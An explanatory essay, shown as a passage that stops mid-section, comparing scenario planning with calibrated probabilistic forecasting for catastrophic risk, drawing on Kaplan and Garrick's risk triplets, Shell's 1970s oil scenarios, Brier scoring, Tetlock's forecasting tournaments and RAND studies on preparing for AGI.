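# Scenario-based and forecast-based assessment of catastrophic risk

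## What forecasts, scenarios and risk assessments each say

Catastrophic risk assessment means judging which disasters could happen, how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Governments, companies and researchers use it to decide what to prepare for, from pandemics and nuclear war to extreme climate change and failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them forecast what will happen, often as a probability. Others write scenarios describing several things that could happen, and many of them don't say which is most likely. The two approaches rest on different views of what anyone can know about an unprecedented event, and they can lead to different plans.

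### One epidemic, four kinds of statement

Suppose that doctors report a cluster of severe pneumonia cases from an unknown virus, and the health ministry asks its advisers what to expect. They could answer in at least four ways. (The figures in this example are invented.)

A point forecast gives a single outcome, value or date without the range of alternatives. For example, an adviser might tell a minister that a virus will kill 20,000 people in the country within a year. The minister can understand this immediately, but cannot tell from it whether 200,000 deaths are nearly impossible or fairly likely.

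A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to one or more clearly defined outcomes. Now the adviser gives a 50% chance of more than 5,000 deaths within a year, a 10% chance of more than 100,000 and a 1% chance of more than a million. The ministry can weigh these probabilities against the price of vaccines and hospital beds. Over many such forecasts, outsiders can also check the adviser's calibration, meaning whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. This works only if the adviser has fixed in advance which deaths count, where and by what date.

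A scenario describes one way events could unfold, without predicting that they will. In this one, the virus spreads before symptoms appear, half the population stops following health advice in the third month, and the first vaccine arrives after fourteen months. The adviser may well add a death toll, or even a range of tolls with probabilities, but the figures hold only if the assumptions do. In *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2023) define a forecast as an unconditional prediction and a scenario projection as a conditional one, and say that modellers usually leave the probability of the conditions unstated. The choice also affects how far ahead people look. During the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, forecasters typically kept to short horizons because human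 behaviour and new variants soon became too uncertain. Scenario modellers looked further ahead by assuming values for both.

With enough extra information, an analyst can turn a set of scenarios into a forecast. Suppose the conditional probability of more than 100,000 deaths is 5% if the vaccine works and 40% if it fails. If the vaccine has a 20% chance of failing, the overall probability is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. Runge and colleagues add that the scenarios must cover the full uncertainty about whatever drives the outcome, and that someone must assign each scenario a weight. They reviewed 17 rounds of American Covid-19 scenarios and found that the organisers had designed none of them to be combined into a forecast.

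In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the epidemic modeller Marc Baguelin described the British government's modelling group and complained that people often lump different products together as "forecasts". One is the projection, which extends the present situation assuming conditions stay the same. Another is the reasonable worst-case scenario, the British government's term for a challenging but plausible form of a risk, which planners use as a benchmark.

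The fourth answer is a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and through which weaknesses. A threat model for the new virus might be that infected poultry pass it to farm workers, local clinics mistake the illness for ordinary flu, no nearby laboratory can test for it, and travellers carry it abroad before anyone raises the alarm. The model doesn't need to include a date or probability. It is useful because each step is a point where somebody could intervene.

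Many specialists use "threat modelling" only for cases that involve an adversary. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe it as the branch of risk modelling in which the path to harm usually includes someone who intends it, such as a criminal or a terrorist group. Usage also differs on what is under threat. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that cybersecurity analysts ask what could harm a computer system and the people who depend on it, while analysts in AI risk management sometimes ask what the system could do to society.

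### Risk as a list of scenarios

The standard way to join these pieces comes from nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario s, with a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

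R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

A health ministry thinking about new epidemics over the next ten years might begin with a list like this one, again with invented numbers:

| What can happen | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local outbreak that doctors contain | 20% | 100 | 26% |
| A national epidemic | 5% | 10,000 | 6% |
| A severe pandemic | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% |
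| Anything not listed | ? | ? | ? |

The rows run from mild to severe, and the last column adds up the probabilities of the listed rows, starting from the bottom. Plotting that column against deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. That formula treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to the certainty of 10,000, and they thought these "clearly not the same thing at all". It also produces a single number, which loses the shape of the curve. Analysts rarely know how often a scenario would occur, so in Kaplan and Garrick's fuller version they draw a family of curves to show how sure they are.

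"Scenario" has a more technical meaning here than in the planner's story about the vaccine. It is a category of events, and the categories must not overlap. In a reactor study, for example, "pipe break" covers breaks of every size. The definition makes every risk assessment a list of scenarios, so the assessment can be no better than the list. Critics had already made this point against the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear power published in 1975. They argued that the possible scenarios are infinite, that any list is finite, and that the dangerous scenarios may be those nobody thought of.

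Kaplan and Garrick replied by making the table's last row a residual category for everything not listed. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a university textbook, still teaches this approach. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that adding a row labelled "other" looks like a trick, but they defended it. Analysts always have one piece of evidence about the residual category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, since otherwise they would have listed it. They can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to update the category's probability.

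If events of some kind occur at a steady average rate of φ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). At a rate of one per decade, the probability of a century without one is about 0.005%, so a century with no events all but rules out that rate. The probability is 90% at one event per 1,000 years and 99% at one per 10,000 years, so the same record barely helps distinguish between those two rates, although one is ten times the other. Estimates for very rare events therefore depend mostly on what the analysts believed beforehand. Reactor engineers can reduce this problem by pooling the records of many similar plants, but analysts assessing a global catastrophe have only one world to observe.

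Touzet and colleagues apply the triplets to advanced AI. They argue that an assessment needs scenarios to give a comprehensive picture of the risk, and estimates to compare one risk with another. They find that AI developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. These measurements are an input to a risk assessment, but they do not show how a capability would lead to harm, how likely the harm is, or how large it would be.

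### Deep uncertainty and ordinary chance

In cases of ordinary chance, the outcome is unknown but the odds are not in dispute. Everyone agrees, for example, that each face of a die has a probability of one in six. A motor insurer can estimate its odds nearly as well, because it has millions of past accidents to count.

Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, adds a third element, disagreement over how to value the outcomes. All three can arise in the early weeks of an epidemic, when experts may dispute whether the virus travels through the air, what share of infections goes unnoticed, and how many weeks of closed schools a given number of lives is worth.

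Kaplan and Garrick would have said that probability can still be used despite such ignorance. They used "frequency" for what can be counted in repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, probability is meant for cases where data are scarce, and two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figure. Analysts of deep uncertainty start from the observation that experts with much the same evidence often disagree about the figure.

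### Why catastrophes are hard to assess

The most obvious problem is that there are few cases to learn from, and for some catastrophes there are none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that assessors of rare and severe risks may have to fall back on structured expert judgement. Researchers have hardly explored the limits of such judgement in the AI field. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which the strategist Herman Kahn founded, recommends scenarios as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. An invented case can show how events might connect, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

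The second difficulty is that most of the expected harm comes from unlikely outcomes. The scenarios in the table above imply an average of 10,520 deaths, and 10,000 of those come from the row with a probability of 1%. Real epidemics seem to follow this pattern even more strongly. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb examined the death tolls of major pandemics over some 2,500 years and found them extremely "fat-tailed". In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of a toll above x shrinks only about as fast as x^(−α), where α is a constant. If α is 1, doubling the toll roughly halves the probability of exceeding it, however large the toll already is. Adult heights are not distributed this way, since nobody is twice as tall as a tall person.

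Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of α was below 1. Such a distribution has an infinite mean in theory, so the average of past cases never converges. The real mean is finite because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, but a short record is no guide to it. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) concluded in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that a point forecast of pandemic deaths is worthless even when it proves correct. They illustrated the problem with a milder distribution, in which 85% of cases fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean. Someone who had seen several typical cases would badly underestimate the mean.

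Exponential growth magnifies small errors in the growth rate. If 100 infections grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day, there are about 40,000 after sixty days; at 12% a day there are about 134,000. Taleb and colleagues show that such errors fatten the tail of the distribution. Their article is a polemic against the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had called for better data before drastic action, but one can accept the arithmetic without agreeing with them on policy. The estimate of α is less certain than the arithmetic because it relies on death tolls, which can only be rough for distant centuries. Cirillo and Taleb also hold that uncertainty about the parameters undermines scenario analyses as well as point estimates.

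People also react to warnings. If a warning of 100,000 infections a day leads a country to change its behaviour, infections may never reach that level, but the warning may still have been a good one.

### From RAND to companies and governments

Kahn developed the modern scenario method in the 1950s at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wrote out hypothetical sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, without giving them probabilities. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, credits him with persuading the Air Force that many outcomes were possible. After Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, the corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell came to him for advice. Both used "scenario" to mean a picture of a future state, whereas Kahn had meant a path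 from the present. Wilson's team attached intuitive probabilities to its four pictures of the American consumer market in 1980, but Wack's team, whose work made the method famous in business from 1972, refused to use probabilities. Two of Kahn's RAND colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how one event would change the probability of another. Consultants spread Shell's approach, especially Peter Schwartz, who helped found the Global Business Network in 1988. Scenario planning for public policy began separately in France, where the philosopher Gaston Berger was working on long-term social policy while Kahn was at RAND. Governments now use scenarios in military training and in exercises for epidemics and animal disease, and climate scientists run their models on shared scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

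### The main positions

Scenario planners who follow Kahn and Wack hold that their first duty is to widen the range of futures that decision-makers take seriously. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that one can speak only of plausibility, while forecasters think they can calculate odds. Forecasters want explicit probabilities on questions that events will settle, so that anyone can score the forecasts.

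A third group, with a strong base at RAND, tests proposed plans against many futures and looks for a robust plan, one that performs acceptably across most of them even though it may not be the best in any. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that when uncertainty is deep, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Taleb and colleagues instead recommend studying the extremes of the distribution and, where ruin is possible, taking precautions without waiting for the evidence.

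Others want to combine the methods. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposed reconciling scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a later paper by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman published jointly by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, sets out a procedure. Planners write scenarios, break them down into observable signals, turn the signals into questions for forecasters, and revise the scenarios as answers come in.

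The remaining disagreements are partly about psychology and partly about method. One is whether writing a detailed story about the future improves people's judgement or makes the story seem likelier than it is. Vignettes, which are very short scenarios, and their background assumptions may influence readers in ways the writers did not intend. Planners dispute whether a scenario without a probability is useful to someone with a limited budget, and whether it is still a scenario once a probability is attached. They also have to decide how many futures to describe, given that each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but cannot make it more probable.

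## The case for exploring many futures

Scenario planners can accept that forecasts are often right. Pierre Wack of Shell thought this made forecasts dangerous. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, so managers learn to trust them in calm years and still rely on them when conditions change sharply. He cited a study of leading American economic forecasters, who had done well for more than half of the period since 1970. In the summer of 1981, however, the median of five prominent forecasts was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, when it actually fell by 1.8%.

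The planners' argument has four steps, and some are stronger than others.

### The likeliest story usually doesn't happen

Suppose an analyst describes how a new virus could become an epidemic in five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. This is still the most likely single path. A path that departs from it at one particular step has a probability of only 8%, but there are five such paths, so exactly one departure (41%) is more likely than none. With ten steps, the chance that all of them happen drops to 11%.

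Multiplying five probabilities of 80% to get 33% assumes that the steps are independent. If the steps always occur together or not at all, the whole story has the same 80% chance as each step. If they tend to prevent one another, the whole story may be impossible. Analysts can avoid the problem by estimating the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each of those estimates is 80%, the whole story has a 33% chance whether or not the steps are independent.

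Wack applied this kind of reasoning to his colleagues' assumptions at Shell. The company's exploration staff gave each of the world's oil provinces a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985, but many managers were in effect counting on all of them. Wack reports only that the chance of all of them succeeding was very small. If the provinces were independent, that chance would be 2.7% for three provinces and 0.24% for five.

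The most likely date for an event can mislead in a similar way. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with three colleagues, say that it shows roughly their mode, the most likely course of events. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was somewhat later. For example, if an event has a 15% chance of happening in any year, provided it hasn't happened already, the first year is the most likely one, because in every later year it may already have happened. Yet there is an 85% chance that it won't happen in the first year, and the chance that it has happened doesn't pass 50% until the fifth.

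This step is a reason to doubt any plan that depends on one detailed story. But it applies equally to every story in a set, so a planner who has written four detailed scenarios cannot assume that one of them will come true.

### The likeliest outcome can hide most of the harm

Consider a threat with three possible outcomes (the numbers are invented):

| Probability | Deaths | Contribution to the expected toll | Share of the expected toll |
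|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 2% |
| 9% | 50,000 | 4,500 | 8% |
| 1% | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 90% |

The most likely outcome is 1,000 deaths, and a ministry that prepares for 1,000 will look sensible nine times out of ten. But, as in the earlier table of epidemics, the average depends mostly on the outcome with a 1% chance, which accounts for about 90% of the 55,400 expected deaths.

This argument works against a point forecast of 1,000 deaths, but not against a full probability distribution, because a forecaster who publishes one has included the worst case and shown how much it matters. Forecasters can therefore accept the second step entirely and treat it as a reason to publish better forecasts.

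Planners can reply that the table's result depends mostly on its last row, the chance of the worst case, for which there is least evidence. If that chance is 2% rather than 1%, the expected toll rises to about 105,000; if it is 0.5%, the toll falls to about 30,000. A forecaster may also leave the worst case out. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, describes a Shell study from January 1971 that was to use "a probabilistic approach" to forecast what governments would take from oil exports. Shell's forecasters apparently couldn't conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The price reached $13 that year, according to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in *strategy+business*.

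One bad distribution doesn't discredit the rest, and the writers could have allowed for a wider range. But they would have needed a reason to think $13 was possible, and scenario planners say their job is to supply such reasons.

### Finding questions that nobody had asked

Forecasters answer the questions people ask them. A health ministry might ask for the probability that an epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people within a year, and receive an excellent estimate. It might never ask whether the country could still import masks once every other country wanted them too. A planner who has to describe the third month of the epidemic must account for the supply of masks, and may notice that nobody knows where they would come from.

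In a passage that Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes, Wack gave scenarios two purposes. One was to anticipate and understand risk. The other, which he considered more important in the long run, was to discover strategic options that managers didn't know they had.

Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, recommends scenario planning partly because it helps identify the right questions to forecast. Its example considers how soon AGI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. Someone who considers both together may find that an earlier arrival is preferable if safety is easy, because the benefits come sooner, even though a later arrival might seem better when timing is considered by itself. A forecast of arrival dates alone would not raise that possibility. Planners who have noticed it then need a forecast of how hard safety will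 be, so the two methods complement each other.

Writing scenarios can raise new questions, but planners who use them can still overlook important ones. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), found almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels in Shell's scenario archives. She concluded that Shell's planners did not use scenarios to discuss atmospheric carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. They had been writing about the future of oil for some twenty years by then.

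### Preparing before anyone agrees on the odds

Two advisers can disagree about the chance of a disaster and still agree on what to do. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage if the disaster happened. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of disaster exceeds 10/2,000, or 0.5%. An adviser who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 20% should both recommend it. Their disagreement matters only if the threshold falls between their estimates. If the measure cost £100 million, the threshold would be 5%, and they would have to resolve their disagreement.

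The case for acting early is stronger when one measure helps against many threats. If ten independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this year, a measure that helps with all of them has nearly a 10% chance of being needed.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues apply this reasoning to AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, April 2026). They define AGI mainly as AI that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and Sarma and colleagues warn that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the matter. They therefore advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise a plan around a point estimate. Officials would then spend less time on when AGI will arrive and more on how to prepare for a range of possible futures.

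The study models its approach on defence planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they disagree about how likely it is. They look for contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding, and the study would give priority to those for which governments are badly prepared. It recommends that agencies add AI to the contingencies they plan for, including the possibility that AGI arrives very soon. It also proposes that they decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues are wary of making such thresholds trigger a response automatically, because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

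RAND has also run exercises in which participants respond to an invented AI crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used one exercise to draw up a list of capabilities, including better biological surveillance and early warning, along with playbooks for using them. In an earlier exercise, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported under the same main title, some participants believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. The exercise exposed an assumption on which the choice of policy depended, without anyone having to estimate the probability of the crisis.

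The defence analogy has limits. Military planners know a good deal about the forces and geography of a possible war, while nobody has seen AGI. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a rough judgement of probability, since planners use it to decide which scenarios to leave out. And a government cannot afford to prepare fully for everything that is plausible and serious. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that, taken to extremes, pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any precautionary spending, and that early regulation may burden small companies or discourage useful research in ways that are hard to measure.

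The study recommends starting with measures that would be useful in any of the futures, such as hiring technical experts in government and building the ability to test AI systems. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, so the decision to impose them still depends on a forecast. The study also accepts that some forecasting inputs, such as trends in computing power and investment, have predictive value. Governments can therefore begin preparing before they agree on the odds, but they will need at least rough odds to decide how far to go.

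The study synthesizes published work. Language models drafted most of its text under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it. The study argues for planning this way but does not test whether agencies that do so cope better.

### Wack's scenarios at Shell

The best-known evidence for scenario planning comes from Shell before the oil shock of 1973. In 1965 the company introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, which planned its operations six years ahead. Wack thought the managers behind it had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Longer-term studies then suggested that the growth in oil production could not continue, and that market power would pass from buyers to sellers.

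Wack's first scenarios, for Shell's French company, failed. He combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French government's policy on oil imports, to make four futures, but managers learned little from them. Wack did learn from the exercise to separate real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that something extraordinary will happen downstream at Rishikesh within two days, and at Benares some days after that.

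Shell produced its first company-wide set of scenarios in 1971, but the directors could not see what to do with it. The team then studied the oil-exporting countries one at a time. Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink, which gave it a reason to raise prices instead of output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the money from producing much more. Wack concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and an ample need for revenue, so none had a good reason to pump the extra oil that Shell's plans assumed.

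In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top management. In the first, oil supply was interrupted in 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate the price. Its versions differed in whether companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. The second family set out what managers would have to believe to expect business as usual. One scenario assumed ten years of low economic growth. Another, the "three-miracles" scenario, assumed huge discoveries in every oil province, exporters willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. The directors took the warning seriously enough to pass it on to the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it.

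By 1973 the team had dropped the second family. It now treated the disruption as certain and left open only its date, its size and how people would respond. It added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late. These let managers measure their regret if they prepared for a shock that did not come when expected. Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in the 1972 scenarios. Wack writes that it soon convinced any managers who still doubted.

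Much of this success came from a prediction, although Shell's planners have always insisted that scenarios are not predictions. Wack's team had examined several futures, rejected most of them, and told managers that oil prices would rise rapidly during the 1970s. The team was right about the direction, but accounts differ on how large a rise it foresaw. According to the strategy+business profile, the planners warned of prices up to $10 a barrel. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and cites the scenario books page by page, says the highest price in the January 1973 set was $6.15. He also recalls telling Shell's chairman, before joining the company, that his own best guess was $10 to $12. If he remembers correctly after fifty years, his single forecast was closer to the actual price than any scenario in that set.

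### What one success can show

Many accounts of scenario planning hold that it made Shell more successful than its rivals. According to strategy+business, Shell went from being the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s to one of its two leaders. The other was Exxon, so anyone who credits scenarios with Shell's rise also needs to explain Exxon's. Testing the claim would require knowing how Shell would have done without scenarios, which nobody can observe. The next best test would be to compare similar oil companies with and without scenario teams.

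Historical evidence about the other companies weakens the story. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes that several of them also warned governments of coming shortages. Kleiner's profile also describes the whole industry as aware of the danger but unwilling to act. Shell's advantage, if it had one, may have come more from preparation than from foresight. Historians disagree about how much Shell prepared. Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios really affected the company's operations, while Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that they had some influence.

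Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of scenario planning at Shell. Both used to work for the company, one of them on its scenario team, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the practice. They found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, despite what they call the mythology of the 1970s. They do think scenarios helped managers question their assumptions and adapt quickly in a crisis. They also report that the practice came close to being shut down at least three times.

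The same scenario work may have contributed to an expensive mistake. One of the 1971 scenarios gave coal and nuclear power a much larger role, and Jefferson connects the scenarios with Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomic, a nuclear reactor business. Shell concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. A fair assessment of the method would count this case as well as the oil shock.

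A fair assessment of Shell's scenarios would count the ones that people have forgotten. By 2013 Shell's planners had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term scenarios and updates. The 1977 round had three scenarios: a recovery of confidence under President Carter, a slow convalescence, and a relapse with rising inflation and conflict in the Middle East. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, the third looks prescient. If the world economy had recovered smoothly, the first could have looked prescient instead. When planners cover a wide range of outcomes, one scenario will often resemble what happened. This is weak evidence of foresight unless the planners said beforehand which scenario they expected.

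One success is only weak evidence that scenario planning works. Suppose that scenario planning, if it works, raises a company's chance of coming through a shock well from 40% to 60%. Someone who thought it 50% likely to work, and then saw one company that used it do well, should now think it 60% likely. Shell's success should move them less than that, because people chose Shell as an example for its good outcome.

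The case does show that a small team can work out from the interests of exporting countries that a disruption is coming, and get the directors of a very large company to listen. Most of the details come from Wack, who was describing his own achievement and by then worked as a scenario consultant, so his least flattering figure is one of the more believable ones. He reported that about a year before the embargo, with the directors already persuaded, at least two thirds of the company's critical decision centres had not acted on the warning.

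## The case for calibrated probabilities

Wack's team at Shell attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so nobody can now work out how well the team judged the odds. Forecasters see this as the main weakness of scenario planning. A planner who describes an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, without saying how likely it is, will look prescient if it comes and can't be shown wrong if it doesn't, because the scenario was only a possibility. If a forecaster gives the epidemic a 10% chance, others can check that judgment, at least over many such forecasts.

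Forecasters also expect people to improve once they can see their own errors. They argue that a government with limited money needs some idea of which dangers are more likely and which are larger before deciding where to spend.

### Why forecasters want numbers

Words such as "might" are easy to misunderstand. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) says that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the context. An expert who said that a war might happen can also explain away a mistake by insisting that the war nearly broke out or is still coming.

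*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how President Kennedy asked the heads of the American armed forces in 1961 about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had roughly a 30% chance of success, but their report said it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report later explained that they had expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy apparently thought it meant better odds than that, and went ahead with the invasion, which failed.

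American intelligence analysts now use a scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", each of which covers a range of probabilities. Officials have defended such scales by arguing that exact figures would suggest more rigour than analysts have. Mellers and colleagues report a test of this defence using more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 people. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of its range on a seven-part scale and recalculated the errors. Rounding to the official ranges raised the average error by only 0.5% for untrained forecasters, but by 6.1% for "superforecasters", Tetlock's name for the most accurate 2% of the volunteers in his project each year. This suggests that rounding removes some useful information from the best forecasters' estimates but little from those of untrained ones.

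### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say something they didn't believe. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference between that number and the probability the forecaster gave, summed over the possible outcomes and averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

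A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance also gives dry weather a 10% chance. The score is therefore:

- if it rains, (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02
- if it stays dry, (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

The same calculation for other forecasts shows how quickly the penalty for misplaced confidence grows:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
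| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Many researchers now count only the squared error for the event itself, which halves every score. On this scale, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and the worst possible score is 1.

Under either version, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces f. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, the forecaster should expect a score of 2[(f − p)² + p(1 − p)]. The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by announcing 70% and 0.60 by announcing 100%.

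Calibration is only part of what the Brier score measures. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. That forecaster would still have received a worse score, 0.42, because the forecasts would not have helped anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. A good forecaster needs both calibration and this ability to tell cases apart, which statisticians call resolution.

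Scores can also show forecasters what to correct. Brier compared the stated chances with what happened in a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. A forecaster with that record should give a lower probability the next time they are inclined to say 90%. Scenario planners who don't assign probabilities have no comparable way to learn from their past scenarios.

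### Deciding where to spend

Imagine that a government has £100 million and could spend it on one of three programmes. All three threats are plausible and serious. (The figures are invented.)

| Threat | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Share of deaths the programme prevents | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 20% | 100,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Dam failure | 1% | 20,000 | 50% | 100 |
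| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 2,000,000 | 5% | 1,000 |

The third programme would save 100,000 people in an engineered pandemic, and the first would save 10,000 in a natural one. Officials who compared only these figures would choose the third, but once they include the probability of each pandemic, the first saves twice as many lives on average. They could not learn this from scenarios without probabilities, however well written.

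But if the chance of an engineered pandemic is 3%, the third programme becomes the best choice. The forecasters' case for using numbers therefore depends partly on whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 3% one.

Officials also have to combine risks correctly over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate, and asking them for probabilities over several periods exposes the mistake.

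### Experts and volunteers over short periods

Tetlock published the first large test of political forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as economic growth in emerging markets, the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Those with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to exaggerate how well they could predict distant events in their own field.

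Experts in Tetlock's study had trouble beating base rates (the frequencies with which such events usually happen) and specialists from other fields. Many readers concluded that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that the data never showed this. The result is disappointing for experts, but it does not show that political events are random. Tetlock had also promised the experts anonymity and held no contest, so they had little incentive to do their best.

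From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored tournaments that tested how accurate forecasts could become. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on topics such as oil prices, military clashes and changes of leadership. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped lead.

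After two years, the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of the days they covered. That figure includes days shortly before a deadline, when the answer may have been fairly obvious, so comparisons with other forecasters are more informative. The combined forecasts were 60% more accurate than the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone, and 40% more accurate than the other teams' forecasts. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10%.

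The largest gain, about 35%, came from how the project combined forecasts. Its formula averaged them and then usually moved the average towards 0% or 100%. If several people with different evidence all say 70%, for example, their combined evidence may justify 80%.

The superforecasters also stayed accurate from one year to the next. If luck had put them in the top 2%, most should have fallen back towards the average. Mellers and colleagues add that the project's methods produced forecasts about 30% more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts, some of whom had classified information. Most of these reports come from members of the winning team, but the sponsor chose the questions and the scoring rule. The reports are good evidence of skill at predicting political events over short periods, but a planner concerned with the next 25 or 75 years needs other evidence.

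### Forecasts up to 25 years old

Tetlock had also asked a few questions with much longer time horizons as a sideline. In 1988 and 1997, he asked forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. The outcomes of all these questions were known by 2022.

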